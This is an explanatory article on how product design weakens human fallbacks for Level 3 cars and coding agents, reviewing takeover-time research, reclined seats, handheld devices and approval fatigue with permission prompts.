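# Product design choices that remove the human fallback from AI systems

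## What a human fallback is and what it needs to work

A human fallback is a person whom the makers of an automated system expect to take over, stop or correct it when it fails or reaches its limits. For example, the manufacturer of a car that steers and brakes by itself on the motorway may tell the driver to be ready to resume control on request, but the driver may be lying back in a reclined seat watching a film. Similarly, an employer may expect a software developer to review every action an AI program takes before it edits code or runs a command, but the developer may be clicking "approve" for the hundredth time that afternoon. In both cases a document names a responsible person, but whether that person could do anything useful at the moment of failure depends largely on how designers have arranged the seat or the approval prompt.

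A nominal fallback exists in the documents but could not work in the conditions of use. A real fallback is one that somebody has tested and that worked often enough and fast enough in the test. An untested fallback belongs to neither class, and a manufacturer who relies on it is guessing that it will work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology and law, warns that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

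### What each driving level asks of the person

Carmakers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The engineering association SAE International defines them in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the relevant ones for the human fallback.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person is still driving. According to the SAE chart distributed by PAVE (2026), an education campaign on automated vehicles, drivers must "constantly supervise" these features and step in as needed. For example, the driver has to notice a pedestrian the system misses. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its limits. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the system's signal to resume control (UN rules call it a transition demand). NHTSA's *Levels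 of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency, says this driver "must be available to take over upon request". At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback as long as it stays within its limits.

Level 3 differs from Level 4 in relying on a human fallback. CCAM Taxonomy's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows SAE, describes the Level 3 person as properly qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive to both takeover requests and evident vehicle failures. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), from the British standards body, adds that the person must be able to intervene within a time that suits the activities the system allows. The British wording is more demanding. If a carmaker lets drivers watch films, for example, the warning must give someone watching a film enough time to intervene.

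In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (Safe Autonomy, 2021), Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues that SAE's minimum requirements for Level 3 are too weak. The system has to give only a few seconds' warning of its own failure, and there may be no warning at all of an "evident" vehicle failure, such as a wheel coming off. A driver absorbed in a film may not recognise a failure that would be evident to an automotive engineer. One remedy is a dependable minimum risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, which the vehicle performs by itself if nobody takes over. But a car that could always bring itself to safety would by definition be Level 4, so a Level 3 car still needs a person in some situations.

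SAE defines each level by the role the design assigns to the person, regardless of what the person is doing. In its example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. This is sensible for a classification, since a car's level would otherwise change every time the driver's attention wandered. A buyer who reads "Level 3" on a data sheet therefore learns that the design relies on a human fallback, but not whether the fallback works.

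### Copilot tools, coding agents and the difference between control and oversight

An AI copilot tool is software that drafts or carries out work for a person who remains responsible for it. A coding agent is a copilot tool that edits files and runs commands by itself, often through many steps that nobody specified in advance. Many agents issue permission prompts, which are requests for the user to approve a single action before the agent takes it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user, who wants the task finished, must also judge whether each step is safe, knowing that an agent may delete files or expose private data. They argue that testing before release cannot remove the need for this judgment, because developers build agents to be flexible and so cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take.

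The driving levels apply loosely to coding agents. A developer who reads every change as the agent makes it is supervising as a Level 2 driver does, and one who does other work until a prompt appears is closer to Level 3. But an agent that has stopped at a prompt can wait for an answer, unlike a car at motorway speed. Permission prompts also differ from takeover requests, which mean that the car needs its driver. The prompts appear throughout ordinary work, and a developer who has approved many harmless ones in a row has little reason to expect the next to be different. Developers then scrutinise prompts less as they approve more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue.

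The developer could also skip the prompts and inspect the finished work the next morning. Whether that still counts as a fallback depends on the distinction between control and oversight in Manheim and Homewood's *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025). Control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure. It includes limits that engineers program in advance and a person who stops the machine while it runs. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of management and policy, to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Manheim and Homewood allow for "active" oversight in real time, but hold that it prevents harm only by triggering some form of control.

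By these definitions, taking over from a self-driving car is control, and so is refusing an agent's request for permission. Reading the agent's log the next morning is oversight, which protects people only to the extent that someone can undo the damage. That is possible with some fraudulent payments, which banks can reverse days later, but not with a collision. The distinction between control and oversight is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood describe an inspector at the end of a production line, who could be classed as part of the production system or as an outside check on it. They accept either classification as long as the documents make clear what the inspector is supposed to prevent and how.

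They are more critical of "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person whose input an automated process requires. They call this arrangement a veneer when the person's job is to approve a result the computer has already decided, in a system that its builders never designed to respect the person's judgement. A sound fallback can also come to exist in name only, even if the machine does not change. Their example is a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a driver can take over when rain blinds the sensors. The plan fails once the owner uses the car to transport children.

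### The six conditions

To rescue a failing system, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, be able to reach controls that work, have the authority to use them, have enough time, and still have the skill. Designers can take away any of these by a choice that looks minor on its own, or even considerate:

| Condition | A choice that removes it in a car | A choice that removes it in an AI copilot tool |
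|---|---|---|
| Notice | Fewer attention reminders | Identical prompts for trivial and dangerous actions |
| Understanding | A takeover chime with no indication of the cause | A tidy summary that hides the commands beneath it |
| Working controls | A seat that reclines out of reach of the pedals | A stop button that leaves running commands alone |
| Authority | Software that overrules the driver's steering | Account settings that let only another team halt the agent |
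| Time | A request that comes only when the system can no longer cope | A prompt that approves itself after a short countdown |
| Skill | Automation of all the routine driving | An agent that writes all the code its reviewer used to write |

Researchers have also divided these requirements in other ways. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say the overseer needs causal power over the system, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the person has the right information, detects it, interprets it, and is able to act, and whether any available action would help.

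Their distinction between detecting and interpreting is useful because the two fail differently. A driver may hear a chime and not know what it means, while a developer may understand file deletion but overlook the one deletion in a long list. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can undermine both. Sterz and colleagues stress that it is most likely with systems that perform well, because people then reasonably turn their attention to something else. People therefore lose the habit of checking, and if nothing bad happens for a while, they learn to be careless.

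Controls and authority are easy to confuse. A stop button with a broken wire is a failure of controls. Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option" because the person only seems able to influence the machine, and they distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. Authority is whether the person may press a button that works. In practice, it is hard to separate from willingness to use it. Someone who has to file a report after every override, and expects to have trouble justifying it, may let a bad output through despite having formal permission to stop it. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can also reward quick acceptance.

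Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they see it as a means of gaining and keeping the other conditions. That is reasonable for a philosophical definition, but it makes sense for someone examining a product to list competence separately, because it can decline over months while the alarms, buttons and permissions don't change.

The six conditions work as a chain. Write p₁ for the chance that the person notices the problem, p₂ for the chance that the person understands it after noticing, and so on, each one assuming that the earlier conditions have held. Then

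P(rescue) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If any one of the six conditions cannot be met, the fallback fails, no matter how much the others improve. A louder alarm does not help a driver who cannot reach the pedals. Moderate weaknesses also compound. If each condition holds nine times in ten, the fallback works only a little over half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

The formula doesn't show that extra time can make up for slow understanding or a seat that has to come upright first, though not for a button that doesn't work. This is why so much of the research on Level 3 cars concerns takeover time, the interval from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input.

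### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why these conditions tend to fail together. She wrote about operators who monitored automatic controls and took over in abnormal situations, mainly in the process industries, with some examples from flight decks.

The argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Nobody chose them because people are good at them, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

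Taking over a process requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After watching for a long time, the experienced operator may have become a novice again, and a novice cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people retrieve well only what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

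Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to learn this. An operator who has to act at once has minimal information to work with. Because takeovers happen when something has already gone wrong, the operator arguably needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Operators also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A worse problem is that the owners installed the computer because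 it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, yet they ask the operator to confirm that it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

The argument rests on known limits of human performance and a handful of studies, and Bainbridge did not measure how often takeovers fail. It also allows for exceptions, such as a plant whose frequent alarms give its operators plenty of practice. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would let the machine shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she would not build the plant. She also wanted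 automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues extend them to coding agents, whose users gradually lose touch with the code they are supposed to check.

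Level 3 cars and coding agents each remove only part of the difficulty of serving as a human fallback. A Level 3 driver no longer has to watch the road, which people do badly, but must still take over on request without knowing what is happening around the car. A developer answering a coding agent's permission prompts has much less time pressure, but must check the decisions of a faster machine from whatever the prompt shows.

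## How long a driver needs to take back control

A Level 3 handover starts when the car reaches a system limit, such as missing lane markings, the approaching end of the stretch of motorway on which it may drive itself, or a crashed vehicle blocking the lane. The car issues a takeover request, usually a tone and a dashboard icon. The driver looks up from a phone or film to the road and returns hands and feet to the controls. Meanwhile, the driver has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it, which may mean checking the mirrors for traffic that only the car has been tracking. The driver then makes the first deliberate steering or braking input, completes the manoeuvre, and takes time to settle back into steady driving.

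These steps overlap, and drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the scene. Researchers have measured some steps far more often than others. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers. Thirty measured how long the driver took to switch off the automation, 25 to make the first manoeuvre, and only three to complete a lane change.

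### Takeover time, time budget and takeover buffer

Takeover time, which ends at the first deliberate input, has to fit within the time budget. The budget runs from the takeover request to the moment when the system stops coping or the car reaches the hazard. Subtracting one from the other gives the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

A driver who needs 3 seconds of a 7-second budget to take back control has a buffer of 4 seconds, in which they still have to brake or change lanes. A driver who needs 8 seconds has a buffer of −1 second and is too late.

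Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. These thresholds come from an experiment in *Take over!* (2013) by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, who reasoned that smaller steering movements only keep the car steady and lighter braking hardly slows it. Cao and colleagues found other laboratories using steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees and, in one case, a brake threshold of 0.036%, so two laboratories could report different takeover times for the same movements.

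Researchers also disagree about when takeover time ends. The international standard ISO 21959 ends it at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers take to mean hands back on the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the driver's first conscious input. They argue that drivers grab the wheel more or less by reflex, and that the time this takes varies little between situations.

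### Two experiments: a crash ahead and no hurry at all

Gold and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator and told them that the automation was flawless. The participants could ignore the road unless the car asked for help. They did a visual search task on a tablet while the car drove along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and at the same moment the car asked them to take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before impact and the rest had 7. A separate group drove the same route manually and got no warning. The researchers excluded four drivers from the automated group who had noticed the crash too early, which left 15 with 5 seconds and 13 with 7.

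| Average result | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Acceleration in the manoeuvre, after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Acceleration in the manoeuvre, driving by hand throughout | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with more time reacted later but still had more time left afterward. The experiment was small and its participants were young employees of a carmaker, with a mean age under 28, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which later researchers have found many times.

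Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway. They argued that experimenters had neglected these and concentrated on emergencies, which are less frequent. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, then took back control when prompted, with no time pressure. They took substantially longer than drivers in previously published studies. Drivers who were reading took longer than those who were monitoring, and their times varied more. A later paper on displays that support takeovers, *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median driver took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on the task.

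### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, with 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The highest came from an experiment that used a 60-second countdown as the takeover request, so its drivers had no reason to hurry.

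An average over such different experiments isn't very informative. The comparisons within studies are more useful, because the experimenters changed one thing and kept the rest the same:

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with an alert driver who has no other task* | +1.19 s |
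| Other traffic around the car* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and by the second takeover they were about a second faster. The measured times may therefore be too short for customers, since the owner of a new car may get the first real takeover request after weeks of uneventful driving, without recent practice.

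It is less certain how much a handheld device slows a takeover than that it does slow one. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. For an urgent request with a sound, it predicts that a driver doing a visual task takes 2.15 seconds with empty hands and 2.71 seconds with a handheld device, a difference of only about half a second. Gold and colleagues had found no significant difference between a tablet in the hand and one in the centre console, but with 28 drivers they could easily have missed one. Zhang and colleagues considered the evidence strong enough to recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible. They cite one experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request.

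Age had no consistent effect, even though reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time reflects motivation as well as ability. An older driver may take over promptly out of caution, while a younger one with faster reflexes may wait because nothing seems urgent. The same explanation fits the effect of the time budget. Drivers with plenty of time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their posture, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care.

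The drivers who matter most for safety are those who never responded, but they had no takeover time to record, so the averages leave them out. The averages therefore probably make drivers look better than they are.

### Simulators and roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the experiments' 2.72-second average with reports from four vehicle manufacturers covering 1,143 takeovers. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the reviewers calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the experimental figure.

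The comparison doesn't establish that customers will be twice as fast as people in simulators, because Liang and colleagues don't report who was driving or what the drivers were doing when they took over. If they were test drivers paid to watch the road, their times are a poor guide to how fast someone reading a newspaper would be. But Zhang and colleagues point out that people in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, which could make them slower than they would be in traffic. The comparison shows that simulator times don't transfer directly to the road, but it doesn't separate the effect of the simulator from the effect of the driver's job.

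The kind of simulator is also hard to separate from the kind of experiment. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) grouped 36 papers by their experimental conditions. Takeover times were shorter and crashes fewer in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave the driver no other task. Zhang and colleagues, who could adjust for the task and the urgency, found no significant effect of simulator quality on takeover time. The easy scenarios may therefore explain the difference better than the equipment does, and a manufacturer could get a flattering result by choosing an easy scenario.

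*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Whatever level of automation the cars had, both times are shorter than the fastest mean takeover time in the collection of 129 studies, so a driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have taken over too late.

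### Why a fast first input can still be a bad takeover

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, whether or not that input is appropriate. A driver who brakes hard after one second without looking behind scores better on this measure than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after three seconds.

In Gold and colleagues' study, drivers in the 5-second group were quicker than those in the 7-second group but made worse decisions. Three, short of time, stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had kept the middle lane clear. If a car had been in the blind spot, the same steering movement could have caused a collision, with no change in the takeover time.

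Participants taking over from automated driving also produced accelerations two to three times as high as those of people who had been driving by hand. High accelerations bring a car closer to the limit of its tyres' grip, where it becomes unstable. Giving participants 7 seconds of warning instead of 5 did not reduce the accelerations significantly, although with groups this small a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Even with 7 seconds, drivers coming out of automation manoeuvred more harshly than manual drivers who had only 5. Unlike the manual drivers, they first had to find out their speed, their lane and what the traffic around them was doing.

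Drivers' control also stays unsteady for some time after their first input. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed 704 takeovers in a simulator by drivers who had been playing a puzzle game on a phone. Steering settled about eight seconds after the driver took over, speed after eight to ten seconds, and heart rate later still. The route must account for some of this unsteadiness, since the drivers were taking over to deal with pedestrian crossings, a complicated junction and a parking space. But other researchers have reported longer periods. Gruden and colleagues describe one experiment in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes after the takeover.

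Gruden and colleagues conclude that the time budget should cover both the driver's reaction and the settling that follows. An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds plus eight to ten seconds of settling comes to roughly 11 to 13 seconds, compared with the usual budget of about 6 seconds in experiments. The longer budget is reasonable in dense traffic or when the driver has to steer around an obstacle immediately, but it is arguably too strict for a simple handover on an empty road, where a slightly wandering car does no harm.

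### Why longer budgets help only up to a point

Drivers given more warning take longer to take back control. In the review half of their 2017 paper, Eriksson and Stanton found that warnings of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds went with mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. Four more seconds of warning therefore left drivers only about two more seconds to manoeuvre (3.96 seconds instead of 1.86). The longer delay is not a loss if drivers use it to look around.

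Liang and colleagues describe the overall relationship between time budget and takeover outcomes as an inverted U. Outcomes improve as the budget rises above the time the driver needs, reach a peak, and then decline slowly. Beyond the peak, the driver has nothing left to do with extra time, and a request that comes long before any visible problem may look like a false alarm. A driver who ignores it is in danger when the system reaches its limit.

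The inverted U is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured its shape. It predicts that an unnecessarily long time budget mostly reduces comfort and efficiency, while objective safety stays high. A manufacturer therefore cannot use it to defend a short warning on safety grounds unless it has evidence that its customers ignore early requests.

The existing experiments also do not show where the peak is. In an earlier version of their review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) list eleven studies, which recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten studies that allow the calculation, the typical takeover time averages 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget adds an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. Liang and colleagues infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. However, eight of the eleven studies recommended the longest budget they tested or a longer one, so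 they do not show that an even longer budget would be worse.

The range of the car's sensors limits how much warning a driver can get of an obstacle. At 120 km/h, the car must detect the obstacle 233 metres ahead to give 7 seconds' warning, and 333 metres ahead to give 10. The car can easily announce the end of a mapped motorway section minutes in advance, but not a crash hidden behind a lorry. This is one problem with any single figure for warning time, including the ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping.

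Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget instead. The car would predict how long the driver needs in the current traffic, add a preset buffer, and request a takeover that far ahead. A driver holding a phone would get an earlier warning than one looking at the road. This is sensible when the car can foresee its limits, but it doesn't help with a sudden hazard, because the car can't give a distracted driver the extra seconds.

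### Why averages mislead

Most takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow responses, because a takeover time can't be less than zero but has no upper limit. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe such data.

Suppose a carmaker's customers have lognormal takeover times with a median of 3 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. About two thirds of them respond between 1.6 and 5.5 seconds after the request. The mean is 3.6 seconds, which leaves a seemingly comfortable average buffer of 3.4 seconds from a 7-second budget.

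The share who are too late depends on the tail. If B is the budget and d is any fixed delay that the design adds to everyone's takeover time,

P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln((B − d) / 3) / 0.6 )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With B = 7 and no delay, about 8% of drivers are too late. Now let the design add 2 seconds, for instance because the driver has to wait for a reclined seat to come upright. The average buffer is still positive, at 1.4 seconds, but about 20% of drivers are too late.

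| Time budget | Too late, no delay | Too late, 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 20% | 50% |
| 7 s | 8% | 20% |
| 10 s | 2% | 5% |
| 15 s | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The delay does the most harm when drivers have little time to take over, because many would have responded in the seconds it takes away. By 15 seconds, nearly all drivers have already responded.

Even these percentages are optimistic, because they count a driver who touches the brake a tenth of a second before impact as on time. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, in which 4 seconds was the shortest that met the collision target. If the invented customers also need 4 seconds to manoeuvre, a 7-second budget leaves 3 seconds for the takeover, and half of them would take longer than that even without any added delay.

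The result is sensitive to the assumed spread, which is wider here than in many simulator experiments. With a log standard deviation of 0.4, about 2% of drivers are too late at 7 seconds without the delay and 10% with it. Fewer drivers are too late than with the wider spread, but the delay multiplies their share by about six instead of two and a half. A carmaker whose customers are consistently quick therefore has just as much reason to worry about an extra 2 seconds.

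Real data support the general shape more than the exact formula. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 study means better than a normal one, but those means are group averages, and individual drivers vary more. They also found that conditions with longer mean takeover times had more variable ones (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more. The example's constant 2-second delay leaves the spread unchanged, so it may understate the longest takeover times.

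Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should stop working from the mean or median. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) summarises their advice as looking at the range of times drivers need to resume control. A carmaker would therefore choose an acceptable share of late drivers, then find the time budget that achieves it. In the invented example, getting the share down to 1% takes about 12 seconds, or 14 with the delay.

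Some drivers, however, never respond because they have fallen asleep or become ill. If one driver in a hundred cannot respond, allowing more time cannot bring the share of missed takeovers below 1%, and the outcome in those cases depends on what the car does by itself.

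## Seats, steering wheels and screens that slow a takeover

Part of the appeal of a Level 3 car is that the driver can do something else during the journey, and designers have proposed seats, screens and steering wheels that make this more comfortable. Each of them makes at least one of the six conditions for a rescue harder to meet:

| Feature | Condition it threatens most | Where it has appeared |
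|---|---|---|
| Reclined seat | Working controls: the wheel and pedals are further away | Ordinary production cars |
| Turned seat | Notice and working controls: the driver faces away from the road and the wheel | Concept cars |
| Handheld phone, tablet or laptop | Time: the driver has to put it down first | Any car whose driver brings one |
| Films and games | Understanding: the driver has not seen the traffic | Any car whose driver brings a screen |
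| Sleep | Notice, then understanding for some time after waking | Any car, with or without permission |
| Steering wheel that folds away | Working controls: the wheel has to come back first | Demonstrators and test vehicles |
| Steering wheel decoupled from the road wheels | Working controls: turning it does nothing until it reconnects | Carmakers' research |

### Reclined and turned seats

*Driver's Non-Driving Postures in Automated Driving* (Yang, 2021), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, describes five experiments on how drivers sit and how well they take over. Yang first asked 122 people online how they would sit for various activities in an automated car. Sitting upright and facing forward made up 71% of the answers, reclining 10%, facing backward 8% and facing the front passenger just under 8%, but for sleeping, 71% chose to recline. Sixteen people then acted out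 such activities in a mock-up of a car interior and used a much wider range of postures than drivers normally do. Yang did not tell participants what level of automation to imagine, so some may have pictured a car that would never need them to take over.

In the second experiment, 32 participants each took over four times during a 40-minute Level 3 drive in a simulator, with the seatback at 24° or 38° from vertical and the knees bent normally or more relaxed. With the seatback at 38°, their hands reached the wheel only 0.15 seconds later, at 1.68 seconds instead of 1.53. They also braked about 30% harder, although the situation was simple and did not call for hard braking. Participants felt unsafe sitting so far back, and Yang suggests that they therefore rushed to reach the controls before looking properly at the road. Relaxed knees made no significant difference, because Yang had moved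 the seat back only as far as each person could still reach the pedals.

Nobody crashed in the simulator, but Yang expects reclined drivers to handle takeovers worse in a real car. The simulator had no doors or interior panels to block their view from a low position, and a demanding memory task kept them awake.

In the third experiment, Yang attached motion-tracking markers to 28 people and obtained complete data from 27. There was no traffic and nothing else to do. Participants knew that a signal would come within 10 to 15 seconds, and on hearing it they had to grab the wheel, turn it a quarter turn and brake as fast as they could. The times are therefore close to the minimum that the body needs:

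| Seatback angle from vertical | Right hand reaches the wheel | Steering movement complete |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.69 s | 1.16 s |
| 30° | 0.72 s | 1.19 s |
| 50° | 0.78 s | 1.31 s |
| 70° | 0.95 s | 1.52 s |

Takeover times begin to rise noticeably somewhere between 30° and 50°, and participants also rated the takeover as more physically demanding beyond that point. Yang advises against reclining to 50° in a Level 3 car and thinks the safe limit in real traffic could be below 30°. Yang tested only four angles, so the experiment cannot place the limit more exactly.

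Even from 70°, participants lost only about a third of a second, much less than if they had waited for a seat to come upright. The bigger problem was that at 50° and 70° they started to steer while their upper bodies were still swinging forward. Some missed the wheel at the first attempt, and others pulled on it so hard that they steered wrongly. Yang also warns that a tight seat belt might stop a reclined driver from sitting up. A carmaker that measured only takeover time could easily conclude that reclining is almost harmless.

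Drivers can already recline this far in ordinary cars. Yang measured the driver's seats of a Porsche Panamera, an Audi A8, a Tesla Model X and a Mercedes S-Class, and found that they reclined to between 46° and 59°. The seats allow this position, but the measurements do not show whether any carmaker lets a Level 3 system run with the seat reclined that far.

Rotating seats are further from the market. Yang's example, the MINI Vision Urbanaut, is a concept vehicle from 2020. Yang tested takeovers only from forward-facing seats, so did not measure how long a driver would need to turn around, find the wheel and take in the road. This presumably takes longer than sitting up.

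### A motorised seat that brings the driver upright

Almost two thirds of the participants in Yang's second experiment thought a seat that returned to the driving position by itself would help. Yang built one from an S-Class seat by running its motors at 16 volts instead of 12. It raised a 75 kg driver from 40° to 25° in 2.84 seconds. At the average speeds Yang measured for the unmodified seats, the same movement would take about 4 seconds in the S-Class and nearly 7 in the A8, which is longer than many of the time budgets in takeover experiments.

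Four ergonomics researchers tried the seat before the main test. They found its steady forward movement useful and gentle enough. They disliked a version that first jerked back and forth as a warning, so Yang dropped that version.

In the fifth experiment, 44 people sat in a moving simulator with the seat reclined to 40°. Each took over driving twice, once with the seat returning upright as soon as the request came and once with it staying reclined. They had 6 seconds to avoid hitting a broken-down car.

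| Average result | Seat stays reclined | Seat returns upright |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel* | 1.53 s | 1.43 s |
| Foot on a pedal* | 1.89 s | 1.67 s |
| Takeover time | 2.12 s | 2.06 s |
| Shortest time to collision before leaving the lane* | 2.35 s | 2.56 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 2.82 m/s² | 2.70 m/s² |

\* Statistically significant difference.

The seat finished moving after 3.10 seconds on average, too late for the first steering or braking input but early enough to support most drivers when they changed lanes, at just under 4 seconds. Twenty-nine of the 44 drivers leaned forward faster than the seat could follow. Six drivers pulled themselves forward by the steering wheel when the seat didn't assist them, and none did when it did. Pulling on the wheel can turn it by more than 2 degrees, which counts as a deliberate input, so the unassisted takeover times may have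 appeared shorter than they were.

Yang concludes that the seat effectively compensates for the disadvantages of reclining, but the data support a weaker conclusion. Yang compared seven measures of performance and found three significant differences. All three are small, with p-values of about 0.04, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for seven comparisons. Steering and lane keeping did not improve significantly. More importantly, as Yang acknowledges, nobody took over from an upright seat, so the experiment cannot show whether the motorised seat made reclined drivers take over as well as upright ones.

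Eighty-four per cent of participants found the takeover more comfortable with the seat, and 68% found it easier. But the participants had already practised two takeovers, and the car had told them in advance whether the seat would move. Yang points out that an owner who gets used to the seat might rely on it and react more slowly in an emergency.

### Devices in the hand, films and games

A driver who is sitting upright may still have to put away a laptop before taking over. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, combined earlier Level 3 experiments to find out which features of an activity delay a takeover. They start from the psychology of switching tasks. The driver has to make a physical switch, by freeing their hands, and a mental one, by dropping one goal and set of rules and adopting another. Someone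 listening to music can watch the traffic and so begin the mental switch early, but someone playing a game on a screen cannot.

The results are in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average takeover times divided by the standard deviation. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, for example, a d of 0.6 means a delay of about 1.2 seconds.

| Comparison | Studies | Effect on takeover time (d) |
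|---|---|---|
| Doing another activity instead of monitoring the car | 12 | 0.66 |
| Having to put something away first | 11 | 0.63 |
| An activity that needs the eyes instead of one that does not | 9 | 0.33 |
| An activity that differs more from driving in its mental demands | 22 | 0.10 |

Occupied hands therefore slow a takeover about twice as much as occupied eyes, and the kind of thinking involved has very little effect. Shi and Bengler recommend a fixed screen over a handheld one, or at least a place where the driver can drop a device quickly. They also warn that experiments with drivers who only monitor the car will underestimate real takeover times, since most people want Level 3 so they can do something else. The meta-analysis covers only how fast people took over, because too few experimenters reported the quality of takeovers in a consistent way.

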